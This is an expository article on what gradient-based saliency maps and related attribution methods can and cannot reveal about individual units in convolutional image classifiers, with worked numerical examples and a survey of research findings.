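# What saliency maps can and cannot show about the neurons of a convolutional network

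## Units in a convolutional network and the two questions asked of them

A convolutional neural network is a program that passes an image, represented as a grid of numbers, through a stack of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the output of the layer below. In a network that classifies photographs, the last layer produces one number for each category on a fixed list, and the network's answer is the category with the largest number. The earlier layers produce many thousands of intermediate numbers. Programmers do not choose what these numbers represent; that results from training, which adjusts millions of weights until the network classifies most labelled examples correctly.

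Researchers who want to know what a convolutional network has learned make two kinds of picture. A saliency map marks each pixel of a photograph by how strongly it influences a chosen number in the network. A feature visualisation is an artificial image that a computer builds step by step to make that number high. Both methods use the derivative of the number with respect to the pixels, and readers easily confuse them.

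### From pixels to activations

In a greyscale image each pixel is a number, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white; a colour image has three numbers per pixel. The first layer slides *filters*, which are small blocks of weights, over this grid. At each position the network multiplies every pixel value under the filter by the corresponding weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. A filter with negative weights in its left half and matching positive weights in its right half gives a large sum where the image goes from dark on the left to bright on the right, and a sum near zero on a blank wall. Networks learn filters like this in training. Sermanet, Eigen and colleagues (2013), in *OverFeat*, found oriented edges, patterns and blobs in the first layer of theirs. Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, notes that a "3×3" filter on a colour image has 27 weights,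 because it spans all three colours, and that a filter in a higher layer spans every output of the layer beneath it.

Two more operations usually follow. The rectifier, or ReLU (for "rectified linear unit"), replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged: ReLU(*x*) = max(*x*, 0). Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. Max pooling then divides the grid into small windows, often 2×2, and keeps only the largest value in each. This shrinks the grid and discards the exact position of the largest value within each window.

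A filter is applied at every position, so its output is a grid, called a *channel*. A *neuron* is one entry in that grid, the filter's response at one position. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses "unit" for a neuron, a channel, or any other part of a network that yields a single number for a given input. That number is the unit's *activation*.

The network studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) takes a colour image of 224×224 pixels and applies 96 filters of 7×7, moving two pixels at a time. Rectification and pooling then leave 96 channels of 55×55 numbers each. Four more convolutional layers reduce these to 256 channels of 6×6, or 9,216 numbers. The top layers are "fully connected", meaning that each unit has a separate weight for every number in the layer below. The last layer has one unit per category, whose activation is the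 *class score*. The softmax formula then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

A unit's *receptive field* is the region of the image that can affect its activation. For a 3×3 filter in the first layer, that region is nine pixels. A 3×3 filter in the second layer covers nine first-layer outputs, which together depend on a 5×5 region of the image. The receptive field grows with each further layer and pooling step. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the influence of pixels follows a bell curve over the receptive field, so only a fraction of the field has any real effect.

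Sharing one filter across all positions separates what a unit detects from where it detects it. Birchfield demonstrated this by training two small networks to tell plus signs from circles, with the shapes always near the centre of the image, and then testing both on shapes near the corners. A network with a separate weight for every pixel scored 73.3%. A convolutional network whose last pooling step covered the entire image, and so kept only whether a filter had responded somewhere, scored 100%.

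### The gradient, and how one backward pass computes it

The *gradient* of an activation *a* with respect to the pixels *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ is the list of rates ∂*a*/∂*x*₁, ∂*a*/∂*x*₂, …, ∂*a*/∂*x*ₙ. If the rate for some pixel is 0.5, raising that pixel's value by 0.1 raises the activation by about 0.05. If the rate is negative, raising the pixel's value lowers the activation. These rates hold for slight changes to this image but may not hold for larger changes or other images.

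A simple example is a network whose input image is a row of four pixels. Its only filter has the weights −1 and +1, so it subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. The filter's outputs pass through a rectifier, then max pooling over all three positions.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 2, 5, 4, 6 | 6, 4, 5, 2 |
| Filter outputs | 3, −1, 2 | −2, 1, −3 |
| After the rectifier | 3, 0, 2 | 0, 1, 0 |
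| Activation after max pooling | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient of the activation | −1, +1, 0, 0 | 0, −1, +1, 0 |

The calculation of the last row runs from the top of the network down. For image A, it starts with a 1 at the activation. Max pooling took its value from the first position, so that position gets the 1 and the other two get 0. The rectifier was on at that position (its input was positive), so the 1 passes through unchanged; had it been off, a 0 would have replaced the 1. The filter's weights then turn the 1 into −1 for the left pixel and +1 for the right one. Raising the second pixel from 5 to 5.1 confirms this, since the activation goes from 3 to 3.1. Raising the fourth from 6 to 6.1 leaves the activation at 3, because the third filter output rises only to 2.1. The fourth pixel's gradient of zero is correct only for small changes, because raising that pixel to 8 would bring the third output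 to 4, and max pooling would then select it.

The same procedure works for real networks, but there is more to keep track of. *Backpropagation as a Nilpotent Linear System* (2026) describes it as two alternating steps. The first step starts with *g*, the gradient with respect to a layer's outputs, and *y*, the weighted sums that went into the layer's rectifiers. It multiplies each entry of *g* by the slope of the rectifier at the matching entry of *y*, which is 1 if the rectifier was on and 0 if it was off. The second step multiplies the result by the transpose of *W*, which is the layer's table of weights with its rows and columns exchanged. This gives the gradient for the layer below, and repeating the two steps leads down to the pixels. For a convolution, *W* has many zeros and many repeated entries.

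The method is appealing because it takes little computation. Finding the gradient by trial would mean changing each input value slightly, one at a time, and rerunning the network, which takes about 150,000 runs for a colour image of 224×224 pixels. A single backward pass computes the whole gradient. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, makes the same comparison for the weights, whose gradient is needed for training. With a million parameters, finding that gradient by trial would take about a million forward passes, compared with one forward and one backward pass.

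### Where and what

Someone looking at the unit in the table may want to know which pixels of a given image matter to it, or what pattern it responds to. The pixels that matter depend on the image. They are the first and second in image A, and the second and third in image B. The pattern is a step from dark to bright, and it is the same for every image.

In the toy network, the pattern can be read from the two weights. It can also be read from the weights in the first layer of a real network, which apply directly to pixels and can be displayed as a small picture. In higher layers, the weights apply to the activations of other units, which is why, as Zeiler and Fergus noted, most attempts to visualise features had stopped at the first layer. The units in these higher layers are the interesting ones, however. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu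 and colleagues (2020) examined a network that had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as airfields and hangars, without object labels. They found a unit in its last convolutional layer that responds to aeroplanes. A simple threshold on the unit's activation separated ImageNet's two aeroplane categories from the other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

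Bau and colleagues explicitly distinguished the question that saliency methods address, *where* a network looks when it makes a decision, from their own question of *what* it is looking for. Birchfield likewise describes saliency maps as answering a spatial question about one image at a time. *Cluster Paths* (2025) applied four attribution methods (methods that assign a network's response to parts of a given image), including the plain gradient, to four celebrity portraits. On the two that the network had classified correctly, the maps mostly marked the hair; on the two it got wrong, they marked eyes, noses and mouths. With only four pictures, this is an illustration more than a finding. The maps also leave open what the network responded to in the hair, since a mark there is compatible with a response to colour, length, texture or outline.

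### One derivative, two pictures

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) addressed both questions, using a network with five convolutional layers followed by fully connected layers, trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. The paper introduced the class saliency map, which built on an idea with a forerunner in work by Baehrens and colleagues (2010) on explaining the decisions of Bayesian classifiers. Simonyan and colleagues also said they were the first to apply *activation maximisation*, the search for an input that makes a chosen unit respond strongly, to an ImageNet classifier. Erhan and colleagues had devised the technique in 2009 for networks that learn without labels.

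*S*_c(*I*) is the score of class *c* on image *I*. Both techniques use the derivative ∂*S*_c/∂*I*, which a backward pass computes with the trained weights held fixed. For the saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues computed it once, at a given photograph, and shaded each pixel by the size of its entry. For the class visualisation, they started with a blank image and repeatedly changed it in the direction of the derivative to raise the score, with a penalty to keep pixel values from growing too large. In the toy network, where the gradient is −1, +1, 0, 0, a saliency map of image A marks the first two pixels, while class visualisation darkens the first and brightens the second. Repeating that change produces a picture of a sharp step from black to white.

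So both methods use the same derivative, but they do different things with the image. Simonyan and colleagues noted that the class visualisation depicts a class as the network has learned it and "is not specific to any particular image", while the saliency map is specific to the photograph from which they computed it.

How Simonyan and colleagues used the map shows which question they meant it to answer. They entered it in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in image recognition. Entrants could make five guesses for each photograph, each with a category and a rectangular box. A guess counted as correct if the category was right and the box overlapped the true one enough, which generally meant that the area they shared was at least half of the area they covered together. Systems usually learn to place boxes from training images on which people have drawn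 them, but Simonyan and colleagues did not use any such boxes. They took the most salient 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as samples of the background, used a standard segmentation program to divide the image into object and background, and drew a box around the largest connected piece of the object region.

The method missed on 46.4% of the test images. The winning entry, by Sermanet and colleagues, missed on 29.9%, but that team had trained a network on the boxes. The Oxford group's own entry from the previous year, which used older techniques, had also learned from location labels and missed on 50.0%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, lists localisation results for only these two teams in 2013. A photograph also counts as a miss whenever its category is absent from the five guesses.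 The network made that error on 17.7% of a separate set of images, so probably about a third of the misses were failures to name the object.

This is a respectable result for a procedure that was never trained on bounding boxes, and it is good evidence that the gradient tends to be large on or near the object. It does not show how much of the object the gradient covers. Simonyan and colleagues expected the map to catch only the most distinctive part, so they used the segmentation program to find the rest by colour. The contest also measures only position, so a box around a dog scores the same whether the network responded to the ears, the fur or the outline.

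Birchfield ran a more controlled test of position. He pasted a white 5×5-pixel square into the top-left corner of every car image in a training set of cats and cars, so that the network could learn to rely on the square. On test images with the square, the brightest point of the saliency map fell inside it 96% of the time; for a network trained on images without the square, it never did. When he removed the square from the test images, the brightest point still fell in that corner in 56% of them. This is to be expected, because a gradient shows where changing the image would change the score, and painting that corner white would change it a great deal.

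The field's vocabulary has made the two questions harder to keep apart. Simonyan and colleagues called both of their techniques "visualisation". Zeiler and Fergus, in the same year, used the heading "Feature Visualization" for pictures made by tracing a unit's response to a particular photograph back to its pixels. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) still used that heading both for methods that find the important regions of real images and for methods that synthesise new ones. *Feature Visualization* (2017), which did much to fix the present meaning, reserves the term for generating examples of what a network or a part of it responds to, and uses "attribution" for finding the part of an example that is responsible for a response. It also mentions that attribution had once been called "feature visualization". Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) divide the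 methods in the same way in *What is Missing?*, so the usage seems to have settled. Readers of the older papers still have to check which kind of picture the phrase refers to.

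## What a saliency map measures, and what it leaves undetermined

The definition of a saliency map has hardly changed since 2013. Hanada defines it as a plot of the absolute derivative of a class score, and says the network "pays attention to" the pixels with large values. Birchfield writes about pixels that the network is "looking at". The formula supports a narrower reading than either phrase.

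### From gradient to map

Simonyan and colleagues began with a classifier so simple that its weights show how much each pixel counts. Its score is *S*(*I*) = *w*·*I* + *b*. Here *I* is the list of pixel values, *w* is a list with one weight per pixel, *w*·*I* is the sum of the products of matching entries, and *b* is a constant. A pixel with a large weight, positive or negative, has a large effect on the score. The score of a deep network does not have this form, but near a given image *I*₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it with one that does:

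*S*(*I*) ≈ *w*·*I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*/∂*I* at *I*₀.

The weights are now the entries of the gradient at *I*₀. The saliency map gives the pixel in row *i* and column *j* the value

*M*ᵢⱼ = maxₖ |*w*ᵢⱼₖ|,

where *k* runs over the three colour values of the pixel. The formula works for any unit in the network, with the unit's activation in place of the class score.

Each step in producing the map discards information, and the expansion discards how the unit behaves away from *I*₀. In a network built from rectifiers and max pooling, the expansion is exact as long as no rectifier switches on or off and each pooling window keeps selecting the same input, but this may hold only very close to the image. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) gradually changed a photograph into a copy with random noise too faint to see, and tracked the gradient for one pixel along the way. The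 pixel's three gradient entries changed considerably, even though the network classified every intermediate image correctly.

The map also leaves out the constant *b*. As Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) note in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, a linear function of *D* inputs has *D* + 1 parameters, so *D* numbers cannot summarise even a linear function. For a single unit, the missing constant sets the threshold. ReLU(*w*·*x* − 2) and ReLU(*w*·*x* − 3) have the same gradient wherever both are on, but the second needs a stronger stimulus to respond. Every unit in a deep network has its own constant, and Srinivas and Fleuret argue that the effect of omitting them compounds.

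Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the effect. In an example from Smilkov and colleagues, the gradient is negative on a dark ball against a bright background and positive on a white ball against a dark one. They found the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black in the standard dataset, but got clearer maps for ImageNet photographs without it. Taking the maximum over the colour channels then discards the colour. The map shows 0.8 at a pixel where the gradient entries for red, green and blue are 0.8, −0.8 and 0, meaning that more red raises the unit's activation and more green lowers it. It also shows 0.8 where all three entries are 0.8 and more light of any colour raises the activation. For an image of 224×224 pixels, these two steps turn 150,528 signed numbers into 50,176 unsigned ones.

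The overall size of the gradient is usually lost when the map is scaled for display. Smilkov and colleagues also cap values at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the picture black. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) notes that when each map is scaled by its own values, an image with only faint traces of a feature can end up with a map much like that of an image full of it.

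These losses are acceptable if the aim is to find the object, since a map for the class "dog" should mark dark dogs as well as pale ones. They matter when someone wants to infer from the map what the unit responds to.

### Two units with the same map

Two units, A and B, each take a three-pixel image *x* from which the average brightness has been subtracted, so 0 is average, positive numbers are brighter and negative numbers are darker. Unit A computes ReLU(*w*·*x* − 2) with *w* = (1, 1, 1). Unit B uses the same formula with *w* = (1, −1, 1).

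On the image (2, 0, 2), both weighted sums are 4, so both units output 2. The gradient is (1, 1, 1) for A and (1, −1, 1) for B. After taking absolute values, both saliency maps are (1, 1, 1). Someone with the image, the two activations and the two maps cannot tell the units apart.

However, A and B respond to different images. For the image (1, 1, 1), a uniformly bright strip, A's activation is 1 and B's is 0, because B's weighted sum is only 1. For the image (1, −1, 1), a dark pixel between two bright ones, A's activation is 0 and B's is 1.

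In this case the signed gradient would have been enough to separate the units, so an obvious remedy is to keep the sign or to use one of the more elaborate methods developed since 2013.

### What other attribution methods change

*Occlusion* replaces the infinitesimal change with a large one. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph. At each position, they recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation of one channel in the fifth layer. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, both values fell when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's answer became "tennis ball". On a picture of a car, the channel depended most on some lettering, while the class probability depended most on a wheel. These are only about three hand-picked photographs, but they show that a map for an internal unit can differ from the map for the network's answer.

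Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works with the channels of a chosen layer, usually the last convolutional one. It gives each channel a single weight by averaging the gradient of the class score over all positions. It then adds up the channels' activations, multiplied by these weights, and sets negative totals to zero. Finally, it enlarges the resulting coarse map, 14×14 for the networks in the paper, to cover the photograph. This map locates objects better than the pixel gradient does. With one guess per ImageNet photograph, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM missed 56.5% of the time, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from the gradient of the same network. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that such a map easily finds a cat but leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat".

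*SmoothGrad* addresses the gradient's rapid fluctuations. Smilkov and colleagues add random noise to the image, compute the gradient, repeat this about 50 times, and average the results. They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the image's brightness range gave the cleanest maps.

*Integrated gradients* addresses a different weakness, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with the function *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). It rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* is the only reason that the output is 1. Their method starts from a baseline image *x*′, typically black, and follows a straight line to the actual image *x*. It averages the gradient along the line and multiplies the average by the change in each pixel:

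IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

The values for all pixels add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called *completeness*. For the flat function, with a baseline of 0, the method correctly assigns the whole output of 1 to *x*.

Integrated gradients depends on how the function behaves along the line from the baseline to the image, as well as at the image itself. Srinivas and Fleuret give a function of two inputs whose slopes are 3 for the first input and 1 for the second at each of the points (1.5, 1.5), (2, 2) and (4, 4). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assigns the inputs (2.5, 3.5), (4, 4) and (10, 6). The output is three times as sensitive to the first input at all three points, yet the second input is rated more important at the first point, equally important at the second and less important at the third. Srinivas and Fleuret prove that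 for piecewise-linear functions, which include rectifier networks, no saliency map can in general both be complete and depend only on the linear piece that contains the image.

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) points out that a pixel can have a large gradient even if other parts of the image carry the same information. Instead of measuring sensitivity, its program, SEAMS, looks for a small set of pixels that is *sufficient* to preserve a chosen output. SEAMS gives each pixel a mask value between 0 and 1, fills in the masked-out parts with a blurred copy and a distorted copy of the same image, and adjusts the mask over hundreds of steps to keep the output close to the original and the mask small.

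In one test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept only the top-ranked 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from their surroundings. A vision transformer, a network that does not rely on convolution, still gave the target class an average probability of 74.2%. The figure was 51.0% when integrated gradients ranked the pixels, and 14.3% when SmoothGrad did. So a large gradient is a poor guide to which pixels suffice. They also compared a transformer with a convolutional network on the same images. The two sets of masks overlapped by less than 15%, although each preserved its own network's output about equally well. They caution that a mask is sufficient only together with the material that fills the gaps.

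Useful as these changes are, every one of these methods still scores the parts of a given image. Units A and B show how little that can help. On the image (2, 0, 2), the methods that are easy to compute by hand give:

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, with signs | 1, 1, 1 | 1, −1, 1 |
| Saliency map | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Occlusion (fall in activation when one pixel becomes 0) | 2, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 2 |
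| Integrated gradients from a baseline of (0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

Occlusion and integrated gradients both keep the sign, but they separate the units less well than the plain signed gradient because the units differ only in how they treat the middle pixel, which already has the replacement value of 0. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same limitation in methods that multiply by pixel values. If black is 0, such a map can never highlight a black ball. A mask does no better, since keeping the outer pixels and setting the middle one to 0 leaves both activations unchanged.

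### A second pattern that the gradient misses

Keeping the sign does not solve the problem in general. Take a unit in the second layer that adds up the outputs of two first-layer units:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*a*·*x* − 1) + ReLU(*b*·*x* − 1), with *a* = (1, 1, 0, 0) and *b* = (0, 0, 1, −1).

The part with *a* responds to brightness in the left two pixels, and the part with *b* responds to a step from bright to dark in the right two. On the image (2, 2, 0, 0), *a*·*x* is 4 and *b*·*x* is 0, so the output is 3 + 0 = 3. The rectifier for *b* is off and passes no gradient back, so the signed gradient is (1, 1, 0, 0), which is *a* alone. The image (0, 0, 2, −2) also gives an output of 3, entirely from the part with *b*.

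On the first image, this unit has the same activation and gradient as a unit with only the *a* part. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives (1.5, 1.5, 0, 0) for both units, and occlusion with zeros gives (2, 2, 0, 0) for both. SmoothGrad distinguishes them slightly better because it also samples nearby images. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is 20% of this image's range, the *b* part is active in about 4% of the noisy copies. The right two pixels therefore get values of about 0.04 and −0.04, compared with 1 for the left two. Values this small would be hard to distinguish from the background on a real map.

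Some units in trained networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated patterns. *Feature Visualization* shows one that responds to the faces of two kinds of animal and to car bodies.

A silent unit is the extreme case. On (1, −1, 1), unit A's weighted sum is below its threshold, so a small change to any pixel leaves its activation at zero. The gradient is zero at every pixel and the map is blank, as it is for any other unit whose weighted sum is below its threshold. But a blank map does not prove that a unit is silent, because the flat function of Sundararajan and colleagues also has a gradient of zero at an input where its output is at its maximum.

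### The argument and its premises

These examples support a general argument:

1. A saliency map describes how one unit behaves at one image.
2. Knowing what a unit detects means knowing how it responds across inputs.
3. How a unit behaves at one image does not fix how it responds across inputs.

If all of this is true, a saliency map does not determine what a unit detects.

A saliency map generally describes one image, even when the method uses several to compute it. SmoothGrad uses dozens of noisy copies, integrated gradients uses a line of images, and Simonyan and colleagues averaged their maps over ten crops and reflections of each photograph. These methods derive the extra images from the original by a fixed procedure, which doesn't include a search for other things that might activate the unit. The exception is a linear function, whose gradient is the same everywhere, so a gradient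 taken at one image holds for all of them. A first-layer unit comes close to this, since its gradient is its filter at any image that switches it on. The gradient of a higher unit varies from image to image because the image affects which rectifiers below it are on.

People also read a map together with the photograph under it. If the map marks a beak, they may reasonably guess that the unit has something to do with beaks. That guess draws on more than the map, and other explanations remain possible, as with the marked hair in the celebrity portraits. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for computer vision, lists this ambiguity among the limitations of saliency maps, since the marked region could reflect the concept "bird beak" or just "bright area".

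Anyone with the network can run it on any image and read off a unit's activation, but nobody can inspect the unit's response to every possible image. To know what the unit detects, researchers therefore want a description of its responses that is short enough for a person to use and good enough to predict responses to images that the person has not tried. Such a description is a claim about many inputs, so one image can refute it but not establish it.

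*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units that respond to fine detail on one side of their receptive field and coarse or smooth texture on the other. They often respond at the edges of objects, where a sharp foreground meets a blurred background, so a researcher who saw only photographs like these could call the units boundary detectors. But they also respond to a change in texture where no object ends. Researchers can distinguish the two descriptions by looking at the units' responses to more images, including artificial ones in which the experimenters varied one property at a time.

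The worked examples show that a unit's behaviour at one image does not logically determine its behaviour elsewhere. A and B have the same map but different responses, and *f* has the same signed gradient as a unit without its second part. A sceptic could reply that such units are contrived, and that a map might still be a reliable guide in trained networks.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) tested, in theory and by experiment, whether a pixel's attribution value shows how the output changes with that pixel. Their theorem covers methods, such as integrated gradients, that are complete and that handle a sum of single-pixel functions one pixel at a time. A moderately rich class of networks contains a network that combines any given attribution value for a pixel with any given way for the output to vary as that pixel changes near the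 image. The attribution value alone therefore cannot show whether raising the pixel would raise or lower the output. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove can reliably separate pixels that affect the output from pixels that do not, provided that the changes to the pixels are small enough.

The theorem is about networks that could exist, but training might never produce the problematic ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several datasets and took 20 test examples from each dataset. In the image datasets, they sampled ten pixels, raised or lowered each by up to a tenth of its range, and checked whether the attribution predicted the effect. Every method they tried on images, including the gradient and SmoothGrad, did about as well as random guessing.

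This is a severe test, because changing a single pixel barely affects an image classifier. When the experimenters tried smaller changes, the computed output sometimes stayed the same. Maps might better predict the effect of changing a whole region, as the localisation results suggest. Still, the experiment is evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived units. In these trained networks, attribution values did not reliably predict the effects of moderate changes to the image they came from, and predicting responses to unrelated images is harder.

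### Gradients at every input

The gradients at every input, taken together, contain the information about what a unit responds to. They determine the unit's function up to a constant, because adding up the gradient along a path between two images gives the difference between the unit's values at those images. If the unit ends in a rectifier and outputs zero for at least one image, the constant is also known, because the unit's lowest value must be zero.

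Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) were concerned that companies offering saliency maps to their customers could be revealing the underlying model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* gives a practical procedure for copying a model from its gradients. One gradient is enough to copy a linear model without a constant term. For a network with one hidden layer of *h* rectified units, the procedure moves along a random line through input space and searches for two nearby points with different gradients. If the points are close enough together, only one hidden unit has switched on or off between them, and the difference between the two gradients gives that unit's weights, up to sign and scaled by its weight in the output. After finding all *h* units, the procedure uses the network's outputs at a few more points to determine the signs.

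For example, the gradient of *f* is (1, 1, 0, 0) at (2, 2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, −1) at (2, 2, 2, −2). Subtracting the first from the second gives (0, 0, 1, −1), which is the missing *b*. A second image also distinguishes A from B, even if the maps omit signs. At (1, 1, 1), A's map is (1, 1, 1) and B's is blank.

The limit therefore comes from looking at one image or a few, not from gradients themselves. For a network with *h* hidden units, Milli and colleagues' procedure needs on the order of *h* log *h* gradients and outputs. No procedure could use far fewer than *h* gradients, because a network with *d* inputs has *dh* + *h* weights and each gradient supplies only *d* numbers. The gradients must also be taken at suitable inputs, which the procedure chooses itself and which need not look like photographs. Its guarantee covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose units have linearly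 independent weights and no thresholds. Saliency maps for ordinary photographs have no such guarantee, and whether pooling them over many images recovers a unit's pattern is an empirical question.

Recovering all of a unit's weights would also give researchers less than they want. Those who study their own network already have the weights. The weights determine the unit's response to every image, but above the first layer they don't give a person a description that can be used to predict that response. Even in the first layer, the picture the weights form can differ from the pattern the unit detects.

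## Why a detector's gradient differs from the pattern it detects

A gradient drawn with its signs and colours intact can still differ from the pattern the unit picks out of its data. This can happen even in a linear unit, *y* = *w*·*x*, where reading the gradient as the unit's template seems safest because the gradient is the weights *w*.

In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained this difference to neuroscientists, who often train linear classifiers on brain recordings and take large weights as a sign of relevant brain activity. In their simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second reading from the first recovers the brain signal exactly, so the best classifier gives both sensors weights of the same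 size. A surgeon who used such weights to locate a brain function could cut in the wrong place. In *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (2017), Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues applied the argument to image networks.

### A filter that cancels the lighting

The heartbeat example works equally well as an image of two pixels. Suppose that a lamp lights only the left pixel, while the room lighting raises or lowers both pixels by the same amount. If *y* is the lamp's brightness and *ε* is the room lighting, both measured from their averages, the image is

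*x* = *y*(1, 0) + *ε*(1, 1).

A unit with weights (1, −1) outputs the lamp's brightness whatever the lighting. With the lamp at 0.5 and the lighting at 2, the image is (2.5, 2) and the output is 0.5. If the lighting drops to −1, the image becomes (−0.5, −1) and the output is still 0.5.

Kindermans and colleagues call the weights the *filter* because the weights extract the output from the data. The *pattern* is the direction in which the data vary with the output, here (1, 0). The *distractor* is structured variation that carries no information about the output and that the filter has to cancel. Here the distractor is the room lighting, with direction (1, 1).

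The filter looks like an edge when drawn as a picture, with a bright pixel next to a dark one, but the pattern it detects is only a bright left pixel.

Two conditions determine the filter. Its product with the pattern must be 1, so that the output has the right scale, and its product with the distractor's direction must be 0. If the lighting falls on the two pixels unequally, the filter has to change, even though the lamp stays the same:

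| Distractor direction | Pattern | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5) |
| (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, −2) |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Changing the lamp affects the filter much less. If the lamp lit the left pixel twice as strongly as the right, the pattern would be (2, 1), but with the original lighting the filter would still be (1, −1). With two pixels and one distractor, the signal affects only the filter's length and sign. The signal has more influence in larger images, but Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the distractor still largely determines the filter's direction.

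The size of a weight is no better guide to how strongly a channel correlates with the class. Haufe and colleagues constructed a two-class example in which the first channel correlates with the class at 0.83 and the second at only 0.04. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and its output correlates with the class at 0.92. The second channel is useful because its noise is related to the noise in the first.

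### Estimating the pattern from data

To find the pattern, write each image as *x* = *a**y* + *d*, where *a* is the unknown pattern and *d* is a remainder that is uncorrelated with the output. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means, and the variance of a quantity is its covariance with itself. Taking the covariance of both sides with *y* gives

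cov[*x*, *y*] = *a* var[*y*] + cov[*d*, *y*] = *a* var[*y*], so *a* = cov[*x*, *y*] / var[*y*].

In the lamp example, the left pixel is *y* + *ε*. The lamp and the lighting vary independently, so this pixel's covariance with *y* is var[*y*]. The right pixel is *ε*, and its covariance with *y* is 0. Dividing both covariances by var[*y*] gives the correct pattern, (1, 0).

The calculation needs only images and the unit's outputs for them, so nobody has to know about the lamp. Because *y* = *w*·*x*, the formula is equivalent to *a* = Σ*w* / var[*y*], where Σ is the table of covariances between pixels, so the pattern depends on the images as well as the weights. If the two pixels varied independently and by equal amounts, the filter (1, −1) would have the pattern (0.5, −0.5), which is an edge. The weights are the same as in the lamp example, so inspecting them could not reveal the difference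 between the patterns.

Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on simulated recordings from an 8×8 grid of sensors that mixed a known signal with a stronger distractor and noise. Across 100 datasets, the filters of three classifiers correlated with the true pattern at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76, while the patterns computed from those filters correlated with it at between 0.96 and 0.99. The classifier with the lowest filter correlation was trained without a penalty on its weights, so penalties helped, but not enough to make the filters readable.

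That simulation was linear by construction, which favours a linear formula. The same paper also includes a check on real data from electrodes on a resting person's scalp. A single electrical source in the brain could reproduce each of five estimated patterns with a correlation of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with only 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters.

### Two senses of "detects"

"The edge" and "the bright left pixel" are both correct answers to what the unit with filter (1, −1) detects, because "detects" has two senses.

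A unit can be said to detect whatever raises its output, which the gradient describes correctly. Brightening the right pixel alone by 0.1 lowers the output by 0.1, and an input synthesised by following the gradient moves towards (1, −1). A unit can also be said to detect whatever its output correlates with in the data, which the pattern describes. Across the example images, the output rises and falls with the left pixel and is uncorrelated with the right one.

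The two senses differ because only the room lighting changes the right pixel, and it changes the left pixel by the same amount, so turning it up leaves the output unchanged. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with a nearly identical example and explains why it matters in practice. If a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex, the weight alone does not show whether the model is using sex to predict performance at work or removing the influence of sex from some other input.

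The pattern can be misleading too. In the four-pixel row from the first section, the filter has weights of −1 and +1 on the two left pixels. If all four pixels vary equally, with a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, 0.81 between pixels two apart and 0.729 between pixels three apart, the formula gives the pattern (−0.5, 0.5, 0.45, 0.41). Changing the third or fourth pixel cannot alter the filter's output. They appear in the pattern because they tend to resemble the second pixel, so they are usually brighter when the output is high. Kindermans and colleagues avoid this by computing a pattern only over a neuron's own inputs. Still, the gradient is the better tool for predicting how an edit to an image will change a neuron's output.

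A similar split exists in the literature on Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its inputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) compares two versions of these values and finds that each is preferable in some settings. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), one version gives the change in the prediction if someone forced an input to a baseline value, and the other gives the change in the expected prediction once someone observes the input. The two agree only when the inputs are independent.

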